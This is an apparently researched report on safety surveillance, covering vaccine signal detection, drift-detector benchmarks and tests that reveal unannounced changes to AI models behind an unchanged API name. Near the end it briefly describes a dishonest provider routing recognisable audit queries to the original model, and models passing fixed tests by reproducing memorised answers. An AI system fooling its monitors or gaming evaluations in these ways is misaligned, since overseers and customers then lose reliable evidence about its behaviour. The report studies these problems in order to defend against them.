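With a concurrent comparator, better record-keeping affects both groups equally. For COVID-19 vaccines, the Vaccine Safety Datalink (2023) compared illnesses in the 21 days after vaccination with illnesses on the same calendar days among people vaccinated earlier. This also avoids a comparison with unvaccinated people, who may differ in their health and in how often they see a doctor. But a side effect that lasts for months appears in both groups and partly cancels out.

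A comparison can also miss a harm that both products cause. Nelson, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *Active Postlicensure Safety Surveillance for Recombinant Zoster Vaccine*, compared people who received Shingrix with past recipients of Zostavax. They warn that if both vaccines raised a risk through the same immune mechanism, their comparison would not detect it.

A signal threshold can't correct a bad comparison, so *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) combines MaxSPRT with a separate correction for systematic error. A simpler safeguard is to monitor an illness that the product almost certainly doesn't cause. In the retrospective study *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) monitored colonic diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, for this purpose.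 A signal for diverticulitis would have suggested a fault in the historical rates, but none appeared. Signals for heart inflammation and severe allergic reactions did appear, before Korean regulators had acted on either.

### Late and revised records

A diagnosis can take weeks to reach a database, and until then the vaccine looks safer than it is. Nelson and colleagues waited 12 weeks after each vaccination before including that person in the analysis. Six of those weeks covered the period in which they looked for most illnesses, and the other six allowed time for the records to arrive.

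Jeong and colleagues reduced the expected count to allow for late records, rather than waiting a fixed time for them to arrive. If they expected 10 cases but past patterns suggested that only 60 percent would be in the database so far, they would compare the recorded cases with 6. Nine recorded cases would then be 50 percent more than expected, whereas without the adjustment they would be 10 percent fewer. The method depends on records arriving at their usual speed.

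Existing records can change too. The Marshfield Clinic Research Institute (2024) reported a signal for a bleeding disorder in the first analysis of vaccines against RSV, a respiratory virus. A quick review of 19 cases recorded after vaccination found that 15 were not new or had begun before vaccination. The review of comparison cases was still in progress. Both reviews are needed because removing mistaken cases from only one group would bias the result in the other direction.

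Ordinary sequential tests assume that nobody will revise the data they have already used. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example in which a third of cases should fall in the period just after vaccination. If the first 4 cases all fall in that period, the probability of this happening by chance is (1/3)⁴, or 1.2 percent, and the test gives a signal. If someone later finds that one of the 4 belongs outside the period, the probability of at least 3 out of 4 is 11.1 percent, which is far too high for a signal.

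In their simulations of the Poisson version of the test, the version used above, one wrongly counted case raised the false-signal rate from about 5 to 8.5 percent, and three raised it to 17 percent. They propose deciding in advance how many wrong cases the test should tolerate and raising the threshold accordingly. Allowing for one such case brought the rate back to 4.7 percent. If no case was wrongly counted, the higher threshold delayed the signal for a true doubling of risk by about two cases on average. This method would suit AI monitoring, where reviewers often change their minds about a label, but waiting for two more cases is a serious drawback when the harm is severe.

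### From signal to action

EMA defines a safety signal as information about a possible side effect that warrants further investigation. Most potential signals are not confirmed. EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 from EMA and 27 from national regulators. By year's end, 26 had led to new product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, 21 were still under assessment, and one had led to a formal EU review.

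Researchers can set a low threshold for a signal because a signal leads only to an investigation. Nelson and colleagues monitored ten main illnesses after Shingrix, each with a 5 percent chance of a false signal, and chose not to correct for the number of illnesses. If the ten were independent, the chance of at least one false signal would be about 40 percent. They got two signals. One was for Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, when they had seen 36 cases and expected 24. By the end of the study there were 86 cases against an expected 96, so the signal was probably false.

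Other signals turned out to be real. In 2005, US regulators licensed a vaccine that combined protection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Rapid cycle analysis showed an increase in seizures, which peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Further analysis confirmed that the risk was about twice as high as when children received the chickenpox vaccine separately. The vaccine stayed on the market, but the CDC advised doctors to give separate injections for the first dose in children under four, unless a parent preferred the combination.

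Linked records can also prevent an overreaction. VAERS received several reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome soon after Menactra, a meningitis vaccine, launched in 2005. The Vaccine Safety Datalink was already monitoring Menactra and found no increase in the syndrome. The numbers were too small to settle the question, but officials were reassured enough to let vaccination continue while they planned a larger study.

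#### The Shingrix signal

The other signal for Shingrix was for Guillain–Barré syndrome. At the second monthly analysis, Nelson and colleagues had found 3 cases, five times the roughly 0.6 they expected. By the end of 2019, after 648,000 doses, they had found 6 cases, only 24 percent more than the 4.8 they expected. Doctors who read the medical records found that symptoms had begun before vaccination in 3 of the 6 cases. Gandhi and colleagues use this episode as an example of how early monitoring can give false signals.

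But the signal also prompted a much larger study of 3.7 million doses, using records from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. The study compared each person's first 42 days after vaccination with the following months and found about 3 extra cases per million doses. In March 2021 the FDA required a warning on the label, although it judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks and that the evidence did not establish that the vaccine was the cause.

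Later evidence supported the same conclusion. A risk summary on the website of Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, now lists the syndrome as an "important identified risk". It cites a second US study, in people aged 65 and over, which found about three times the usual risk in the 42 days after vaccination. GSK (2026), the manufacturer, mentions the early surveillance signal in its rationale for that study. In February, the FDA (2026) approved adding the study to the label.

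The fivefold increase did not persist, but its disappearance was poor evidence of safety. At 3 extra cases per million, 648,000 doses would cause about 2 extra cases, for a total of 6.8. Nelson and colleagues counted 6 cases, which is at least as consistent with that total as with the 4.8 expected without any effect. They acknowledged that their study did not settle the question. Before an AI company closes an investigation because a warning signal has disappeared, it should likewise calculate whether its data could have revealed the harm.

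### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, proposed a system in which patients, doctors, hospitals and developers could report an "adverse AI-system reaction". Each report would include the system's version, the hardware and software around it, and the events that led to the error. Developers would also publish regular safety updates, as drug manufacturers do. Because this is a proposal, the evidence for it comes mainly from medicines, which differ from AI systems in several ways.

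#### Exposure and reporting

A vaccination is a single event with a date, but exposure to a chat model could be counted in requests, conversations or users. Suppose 50,000 people send a million requests and 10 people are harmed. The rate is 1 per 100,000 requests or 1 per 5,000 users. If everyone then uses the model twice as much at the same risk per request, the rate per user doubles. The company has to choose a unit before monitoring starts, and that unit should match the one in the certificate.

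Whichever unit it chooses, the company can count exposures from its own logs, which gives it the denominator that VAERS lacks. But it usually doesn't have the outcomes, because nothing connects a conversation to a later hospital visit or crime. Public incident databases don't fill this gap. Balendran and colleagues cite a count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014, but without a measure of how much AI was used, that count can't show whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous. A hospital can track outcomes more easily because it can link a model's output to the same patient's later diagnosis.

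Voluntary reports would be especially misleading for the request filter. A user may well complain when the filter blocks a harmless question, but has no reason to report receiving harmful instructions they wanted. Complaints would therefore mostly measure false positives, and they would fall if an update made the filter too lenient.

#### Comparison and reproduction

Unlike vaccine researchers, companies can randomly send some requests to the old version of a system and the rest to the new one. This lets them compare the versions over the same period without the usual differences between groups. But the comparison measures only the effect of the update. If both versions miss new slang equally often, it won't reveal the problem, so the company still has to check the misses against the 2 percent limit.

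A single case is also easier to investigate with an AI system than with a drug. Doctors sometimes test whether a drug caused a reaction by giving it again, which can be dangerous. Balendran and colleagues suggest that AI developers try to reproduce the error, then remove or replace parts of the system to find the one responsible. This works only if the company has kept the exact version of the system and all its inputs. If the system's answers vary at random, one failed attempt to reproduce the error proves little.

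#### A product that changes every week

Gandhi and colleagues explain that rapid cycle analysis suits vaccines because exposure is brief, the illnesses of interest usually follow soon afterwards, and many people receive the same product in a short time. They found no published studies that applied it to other medicines. Balendran and colleagues note that regulators mostly approve "locked" medical AI systems, which don't change after approval. The comparison with a vaccine is reasonable for these systems.

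MaxSPRT works poorly for a product that changes every week. Suppose a severe harm normally follows one use in a million, and a system has 2 million uses a week. If a version lasts ten weeks, the company expects 20 cases at the normal rate, and by Kulldorff and Silva's figures MaxSPRT has a 92 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the risk. If the version lasts one week, the company expects 2 cases and the chance falls to 26 percent. If the records took 12 weeks to arrive, the company would have replaced each weekly version long before it could run the test.

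The company could pool the versions, but then a bad one is hard to see. If one version in ten doubles the risk for its week, the total rises only from 20 to 22 expected cases. Pooling makes more sense for versions that differ only in ways unlikely to affect the harm, and the company should decide which versions qualify before it sees the results. It also needs the version recorded on every report. Otherwise it could see signs of a problem without being able to tell which version is responsible, as with the shingles vaccine reports that didn't name which of the two products was given.

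## What benchmarks of drift detectors measure

A company choosing a monitor for its filter would want to know how quickly each one detects a change and how often it raises a false alarm. Computer scientists have compared drift detectors on shared datasets for about two decades, but many of these comparisons measure the accuracy of a model that retrains after every alarm. A detector can score well on that measure even if it detects no changes.

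### What a benchmark needs

A drift benchmark is a stream of cases in a fixed order. The detector processes them one at a time, and researchers compare its alarms with the known times of the real changes. The stream must also include a stretch with no change, in which every alarm is false, and labels if the detector tracks errors.

Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, lists the usual scores. They include the share of changes that the detector misses, the average delay before it detects the others, and the average time between false alarms, which corresponds to the average run length. A common summary, the mean time ratio, combines all three:

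(time between false alarms ÷ delay) × share of changes detected.

Detectors with the same ratio can differ greatly in detection delay and in how often they raise false alarms. Suppose two detectors both find every change, but one has a delay of 10 cases and a false alarm every 1,000 cases, while the other has a delay of 1,000 cases and a false alarm every 100,000. Both score 100. At 1,000 labels a week, the first would raise a false alarm every week and the second about every two years.

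Real data rarely come with known change times, so most benchmarks use artificial data streams. For example, the AGRAWAL generator produces fictional loan applications and labels each one approved or rejected according to one of ten rules. Switching the rule creates a change at a known time.

Komorniczak tested seven generators and found that the changes in two of them, AGRAWAL and Sine, barely affected a classifier's accuracy. A benchmark that counts every missed change as an error would therefore penalize a monitor for correctly not raising an alarm about a harmless change.

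### Two standard detectors

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, dates from 2004 and applies the idea of a control chart to a classifier's error rate:

1. After each label, calculate the error rate p over the n cases so far, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
2. Record p and s at the point where p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s exceeds p_min + 2s_min, give a warning and start storing cases.
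4. If p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min, raise an alarm, rebuild the classifier from the stored cases and start again.

Suppose the request filter misses 0.7 percent of 10,000 labelled harmful requests. Ignoring random fluctuations, DDM's alarm limit is then 0.95 percent. If the miss rate jumps to 4 percent, the alarm comes after about 510 more requests. But DDM bases its limit on the filter's own best past performance, not on the certificate, so a rise to 1.4 percent also triggers an alarm, after about 3,200 requests, even though the certificate allows 2 percent.

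DDM can also raise false alarms when errors are rare. It usually waits for 30 cases before it can raise an alarm. A filter with a 0.7 percent miss rate has an 81 percent chance of catching all 30. If it does, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next miss triggers a false alarm. Waiting for 100 cases reduces the chance of a perfect start to about 50 percent.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, dates from 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and, in principle, checks every split of the window into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and drops the oldest results until no split exceeds the threshold. While the error rate stays the same, the window grows and ADWIN can detect smaller differences.

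For parts of n₀ and n₁ cases, the simplest threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

√( ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) ), where n = n₀ + n₁.

With δ = 0.2 percent, this version would need about 63,000 requests to detect the jump in the filter's miss rate from 0.7 to 4 percent. A version that also uses the variance of the results, which is small when misses are rare, would need about 880. The parameter δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, not over the filter's lifetime, so a setting of 0.2 percent allows up to one false alarm every 500 requests on average. In practice, false alarms are usually much rarer.

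### The Electricity dataset

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 150 papers and found that the field relied on about 15 real-world datasets. Electricity was probably the most popular. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the power market in New South Wales, Australia, and the task is to predict whether the price will go up or down.

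Nobody knows exactly when the data in the Electricity dataset drifted, so researchers usually score a detector indirectly, by replacing or resetting the classifier after each alarm and measuring classification accuracy over the whole stream. For example, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) reports that adding a detector significantly improved accuracy on Electricity. The paper does not establish whether the detector responded to abrupt changes or to an accumulation of gradual ones.

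Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, showed that a much simpler method, predicting that the price will move in the same direction as last time, is right 85 percent of the time on this test. It would be right only 51 percent of the time if successive labels were independent, but prices keep moving in one direction for almost seven half-hours on average. Of 17 published results that Žliobaitė collected for adaptive classifiers, 11 were below 85 percent.

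Žliobaitė then considered a detector that raises alarms at random. The classifier ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label has been more common since the last alarm. It is right 58 percent of the time with no alarms and 85 percent of the time with an alarm after every case. Between these extremes, accuracy rises with the number of alarms, even though the alarms have nothing to do with drift, because each alarm makes the classifier discard older labels, and on this dataset the latest label is the most useful.

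In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, Bifet (2017) reached a similar conclusion and argued that researchers should not evaluate drift detectors only through classifiers. According to Komorniczak, rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy in Bifet's tests than any drift detector did.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, repeated the comparison on 11 streams. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on three of them. The last four rows all use a naive Bayes classifier, which keeps learning between resets. The two INSECTS streams come from recordings of mosquitoes.

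| Method | Electricity | INSECTS, abrupt changes | INSECTS, incremental change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Never reset | 76.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Reset when DDM raises an alarm | 82.4 | 61.2 | 52.5 |
| Reset when ADWIN raises an alarm | 82.3 | 63.2 | 52.6 |
| Reset every 60 cases | 86.3 | 54.2 | 39.2 |

Resetting on a fixed schedule works better than either detector on Electricity, but worse than both on the mosquito streams, where repeating the last label works badly. A detector's apparent value therefore depends heavily on how similar neighbouring labels are.

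#### Why accuracy is a poor measure of detection

Even on a stream without this problem, accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. Komorniczak generated 500 artificial streams and used a detector that raised alarms at random, so that any pattern would come from the scoring method. Higher accuracy correlated with fewer missed changes but also, more weakly, with more frequent false alarms. During a gradual change, several alarms in a row can improve accuracy because the model is rebuilt on newer data after each one.

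An unnecessary rebuild does little harm in a benchmark where the next labels arrive immediately, but a false alarm could lead the company with the filter to retest or withdraw its product unnecessarily.

Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and call drift detection "ill-posed", partly because researchers usually can't verify whether a change in real data was a drift. In their tests, the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it used a detector, and random forests that retrained at regular intervals were among the best methods. This is a good argument against using detectors just to decide when to retrain, but a weaker one against monitoring a certificate. The company's certificate doesn't cover a retrained model, so regular retraining would require regular recertification. The company can also check whether its filter misses more than 2 percent of harmful requests without determining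 whether the distribution has drifted.

### Streams with controlled changes

Souza and colleagues created the INSECTS streams to provide real data with known changes. They built an optical sensor that records how a flying insect's wings and body interrupt a beam of light. Most of the streams use three mosquito species, with males and females as separate classes. Mosquitoes' wing-beat frequency changes with temperature, so the researchers recorded the insects at temperatures from 20 to 40°C. They arranged the recordings to follow a chosen temperature pattern and removed the temperature from the data.

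One stream has 52,848 recordings and five abrupt temperature changes. Another has 905,145 recordings of many insect species in random order. The paper's text describes the second stream as free of drift, but the paper's summary table lists changes throughout. The text seems right, because temperature varies between recordings but the random order keeps the overall distribution the same.

The table shows results for seven detectors, each with a naive Bayes classifier. SEED and STEPD compare older results with newer ones, as ADWIN does.

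| Detector | Accuracy with five changes | Alarms with five changes | Alarms in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 60.4% | 5 | 3 |
| Page–Hinkley | 62.1% | 6 | 52 |
| ADWIN | 62.5% | 7 | 237 |
| CUSUM | 64.6% | 8 | 155 |
| EWMA | 65.4% | 90 | 0 |
| SEED | 65.7% | 21 | 98 |
| STEPD | 66.0% | 28 | 444 |

DDM raised exactly five alarms for the five changes, though not necessarily at the right times, and had the lowest accuracy. STEPD had the highest accuracy but raised 28 alarms, at least 23 of which were false or redundant. With no detector, the classifier was right 50.8 percent of the time. A score called lift-per-drift divides the improvement over that baseline by the number of alarms, which gives DDM 1.9 points per alarm and STEPD 0.5. This score ranks DDM above STEPD, but neither it nor accuracy measures detection delay.

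The random-order stream is more informative about false alarms. ADWIN raised one about every 3,800 cases and STEPD one about every 2,000, whereas DDM averaged one every 300,000. Earlier alarms may have caused some of these, because each alarm resets the classifier and its error rate then changes as it relearns. EWMA raised no alarms, but it also raised none on a stream in which the temperature rose steadily from 20 to 40°C, where DDM raised one.

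These streams have limits as a test. Souza and colleagues also varied the class proportions over time, so some alarms that look false may be responses to that variation. Five changes are also so few that a detector could find them all and still have a true detection rate as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even so, such data are rare. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) describes a fundamental shortage of adequate benchmark data and names only two real datasets with known drift, INSECTS and TüEyeQ.

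### Comparisons of detectors without labels

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) started from 61 publications on detectors that never need labels. It excluded 15 because their descriptions were not precise or complete enough to implement reliably, and 36 for other reasons. Of the remaining ten detectors, three were too slow or depended on chance, and the other seven were tested on 11 real data streams.

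Lukats and colleagues recommended three detectors, depending on which score matters most to the user. One, the Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), trains a classifier to tell older inputs from recent ones and raises an alarm if the classifier is accurate enough. However, only one of the 11 streams had known change times. For the others, they had to use accuracy or lift-per-drift, and they reported problems with both lift-per-drift and the mean time ratio.

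In Gower-Winter and colleagues' 2026 comparison, one version of D3 had a median rank of 9 among all the methods tested with naive Bayes, while DDM had 14 and ADWIN had 16. This is a good result for a detector that uses no labels, but the ranks measure accuracy, so they don't show that D3 is better at detecting harmful changes.

An earlier study, *Failing Loudly* by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), avoided the retraining problem by testing detection directly. The researchers altered images in known ways, such as by adding noise or removing some of the examples in one class, then tested whether various methods could tell a batch of altered data from the original. The best approach applied statistical tests to the outputs of a classifier trained on the original data. But each test compared one batch with another, so the study did not measure detection delay or false alarms over a long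 deployment.

Wild-Time, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues (2022), contains five dated datasets with realistic changes over time, for tasks that include news classification and patient prognosis. On average, models performed about 20 percent worse on data from later periods. The benchmark compares ways of training models to perform better on later data, but it doesn't mark when a model became unacceptable.

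Older evaluation practices are still in use. In October, *AIBL* (2026) tested a new learning method on the Electricity dataset, with each correct label arriving before the next prediction. It rightly did not report recovery times, because the dataset has no marked drift points.

### What a benchmark for expiry would contain

A benchmark for certificate expiry would have to start with a claim, such as a limit on a fixed model's error rate in each calendar month. A detector should then raise an alarm when the error rate exceeds that limit, which may be long after the drift began.

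The benchmark would also need both benign and harmful changes. For a model that predicts sepsis, Prinster and colleagues give the example of an influx of young adults, which would be benign because the training data cover them well and their risk is easier to predict. Their example of a harmful change is a new microbe that makes children especially ill. A detector that raised an alarm for both would score well on an ordinary drift benchmark but badly on this one. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor detects at least 95 percent of harmful changes, the benchmark would need at least 59 of them, and 59 would be enough only if the monitor detected every one.

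A monitor would have to go through about three million quiet cases without an alarm to show, with the same confidence, that its false alarms come no more than once per million cases. Even the random-order INSECTS stream is too short for this, because a monitor that raised no alarms on it would have demonstrated an average run length of only about 300,000 cases.

Benchmarks should deliver labels as late as they would arrive in practice, because the delay can change results considerably. When Gower-Winter and colleagues let an adaptive random forest update only every 50 cases on the Electricity dataset, instead of after every case, its accuracy fell from 88.3 to 81.1 percent. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, by Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, surveys detectors for settings where labels are late or missing.

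#### The closest existing tests

A researcher could turn the INSECTS stream with abrupt changes into a small benchmark for certificate expiry. They would train a classifier on part of the first segment, freeze it so that it couldn't recover from a change by learning, and certify a limit on its error rate. The labels in each later segment would then show whether the change before it was benign or harmful. But the first segment has only 14,352 recordings, too few for a useful count of false alarms.

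Amoukou and colleagues used a larger dataset for their label-free monitor, with about 7,300 artificial shifts, and it distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) has perhaps the closest design. Its tests include tissue slides from different hospitals and set a limit on the error rate over a recent window. Labels arrive late and are limited in number. The researchers measure how often the system violates its safety requirement, how quickly it recovers and how much its actions cost. However, the controller they score can also hand cases to people or return to an earlier model. A controller that handed over every case would have no violations, so a low count doesn't by itself show that the monitor is good at detecting expiry.

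None of these tests has all the parts, but the company could build its own from labelled requests by freezing the filter and mixing slang into ordinary traffic at a chosen moment. In the earlier example, slang in 5 percent of harmful requests would be a benign change and slang in 20 percent would be a harmful one. The company could also resample ordinary requests to create quiet periods of any length. However, resampling would break up the clusters of near-identical attacks in real traffic, so the benchmark would probably underestimate false alarms.

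## Changes in language models and agents behind an unchanged name

Companies keep changing the products they build on language models, often without changing the name. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different, larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues were monitoring the service from outside and detected the change from its answers, then found the switch in the company's public changelog (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). A customer who neither monitored the answers nor read the changelog would have kept relying on tests of the old model.

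### What the certificate covers

A safety certificate for a language model or agent applies to the whole system as the developer tested it, so it has to specify that system exactly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators describe the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its safeguards and its harness. The harness is the software around the model that manages its prompts, carries out its actions and retries failed steps. A certificate also needs to cover the serving software, the system prompt and any memory.

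| Part | How it can change under the same name | What the operator can record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that training sets) | Further training, or a compressed copy that is cheaper to run | A hash of the file |
| Serving software and hardware | A new compiler, or a routing error | Software versions, and which server answered each request |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A new line about the length of answers | The full text |
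| Default settings | Less reasoning before each answer | The value for each request |
| Tools and harness | Access to a browser, or a better way to retry | Version numbers and permissions |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The contents at the start of each session |
| Safeguards | A classifier that no longer runs on some requests | Its version, its threshold and whether it ran |

The operator can detect most of these changes without statistics, for example by comparing file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the hash of a file on a server differs from the one in the certificate, the evidence behind the certificate no longer applies to the system on that server.

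Correct records don't guarantee correct behaviour, because a faulty compiler can make a model with the right weights give bad answers. The operator also can't record a harness that a customer builds, or control the web pages that an agent reads. Customers and regulators usually can't see the operator's records.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

On 5 August 2025, a routing bug began to degrade some answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the share of requests affected was small at first, rose from 29 August, and reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Two other bugs overlapped with this one. A misconfiguration corrupted some output, and a compiler error affected models running on Google's TPU chips.

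Users complained about Claude's performance, but the problem looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Detailed user reports eventually helped the company isolate the bugs.

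A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from the average failure rate. If it raises the failure rate from 10 to 20 percent on 1 percent of requests, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. If it affects 16 percent of requests, the overall rate rises by 1.6 points.

Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, the fix was complete on Google Cloud's service on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September. For two weeks, therefore, some servers running under the same model name had the fix and others didn't. In its postmortem, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems.

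### Three product changes in 2026

The following spring, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reported that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes, none of which involved the model's weights.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
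| Old reasoning deleted from sessions after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the agent became forgetful |
| New length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its tests showed much faster answers but slightly lower intelligence, and reversed it after users objected. The second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff. Its effect appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that always began a new session could not have found it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the problem harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

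Anthropic tested the new system prompt internally for several weeks and saw no drop in the evaluations it had chosen. During the investigation, it removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. It found a 3 percent drop in one of them and withdrew the change. The three faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

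Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version of the product. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

#### What the incidents mean for safety

Both incidents reduced quality, but neither account measures safety, so they are not evidence that any safety claim became false. They show that a well-resourced company can miss important changes in its own system for weeks. From 4 March, the evidence for a certificate covering Claude Code with the default settings would no longer have supported it. These changes would not have affected a certificate for the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, because Anthropic found that they did not reach the API.

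Anthropic itself made all three changes to Claude Code, so a rule to retest after every change would have applied each time. Anthropic did run tests, but they were not sensitive enough. A log can show when to retest, but the retest still has to be able to detect the harm.

A missing safeguard may stay hidden longer than a loss of quality because users have little reason to report it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in a classifier that went unnoticed by Anthropic for eleven months. After disclosing the gap, the company raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Such a gap is closer than a loss of quality to the failure that a safety certificate has to guard against. A record of whether the classifier ran on each request might have revealed it much sooner.

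### Rerunning a fixed test set

A company can check for changes in its system by regularly sending the same prompts to the live service. It already knows the correct answers, so it doesn't have to wait for labels. Because the prompts stay the same, any change in the results beyond random variation must come from the system or the scoring. Fresh labelled traffic also reflects changes in what users ask, so the company needs both kinds of data.

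Changes to the request filter are easy to detect because its 10,000 certification requests are on file and a classifier normally gives the same score to the same input. If many scores differ when the requests are rerun, something in the system has changed, even if the number of misses is still 70.

A chat model's answers vary at random, so the company needs enough prompts to distinguish a real decline from chance. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 90 percent chance of detecting a drop of size δ, the approximate number is

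n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × v / δ² = 8.56 × v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the result for one prompt. Suppose the model's pass rate falls from 80 to 77 percent. With new prompts each time, v is about 0.17, and the company needs about 1,600 of them even if it knows the old rate exactly.

Rerunning the same prompts takes fewer prompts than drawing new ones, because only the prompts whose results change add noise. If 5 percent go from pass to fail and 2 percent from fail to pass, the pass rate drops three points, the variance v is about 0.07, and the test needs about 670 prompts (n). Detecting a one-point drop with the same amount of change would take about 6,000. These figures are for a single test, so a company that tests every day also needs CUSUM or a betting score to limit the false alarms that build up over repeated tests.

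### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Customers can't inspect the weights behind an API, but they can test whether the distribution of its answers has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared samples from 31 commercial API endpoints with samples from the weights that Meta had released for four Llama models, and found differences at 11 of the endpoints. The test detected known alterations at a median rate of 77.4 percent, using an average of 10 samples per prompt.

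*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over many requests. A randomly chosen result from a deliberately altered model scored higher than one from an unaltered model 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent for a fixed set of 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour would cost $0.14 a year with the one-letter test and $332 with the algebra questions.

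Over more than four months, the researchers checked 189 endpoints hourly and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the researchers could not confirm how many of the changes were real. Most APIs also don't return the log probabilities that the method needs. Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them.

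#### Prompts with nearly tied answers

The 2026 method that detected Together AI's switch needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which the model gives two first tokens almost equal probability. At the lowest randomness setting, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights can make the model give the same one every time.

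If the two answers are equally likely, three samples from an unchanged model will agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent, so one prompt is not enough. With five independent prompts, an unchanged model will give three matching answers to every prompt with probability (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. A company could raise an alarm whenever this happens, and would need only 15 very short requests to detect a change that breaks all five ties. If the change breaks only some of them, the company needs a less strict rule or more samples.

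In a 23-day trial, Chauvin and colleagues tested 53 endpoints, using up to five prompts and three samples a day at each. They counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and found eight.

A fault on only some of the servers is much harder to detect this way. If it breaks a tie between two answers but affects only 16 percent of requests, as in the worst hour of the 2025 routing bug, the favoured answer's share rises from 50 to 58 percent. Detecting that change takes about 400 samples instead of a handful. A customer collecting three samples a day would not have enough until months after the bug was fixed.

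#### Limits of identity tests

These tests detect a loss of support, not expiry. The 2026 method can often detect a single step of further training, which will rarely make a safety claim false. A certificate can also expire while the model stays the same, because users or attackers have changed. The tests still give a customer or regulator an inexpensive way to decide when to run a more expensive safety test.

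A dishonest provider could also recognise the test queries and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this objection and proposes a method that needs fewer unusual queries. Ordinary-looking prompts are harder to recognise, but they usually cost more. *You've Changed* (2025) compares larger samples of generated text and suggests that developers share the cost by collecting samples together. An operator that tests its own service does not have to guard against deception and can compare hashes and software versions, which is cheaper and more exact.

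### New uses and models that recognise a test

The main weakness of a fixed test set is that it becomes outdated. A set from January contains no slang from June and no attacks invented in July. Its prompts can also leak into training data, and a new model may then pass by reproducing memorized answers. The company can keep one part of the set unchanged for comparison and regularly replace the rest with recent traffic and new attacks. It should report results for the two parts separately, because a decline on the unchanged part suggests a fault in the system, while a decline on the new part alone suggests that the system no longer suits its current use.

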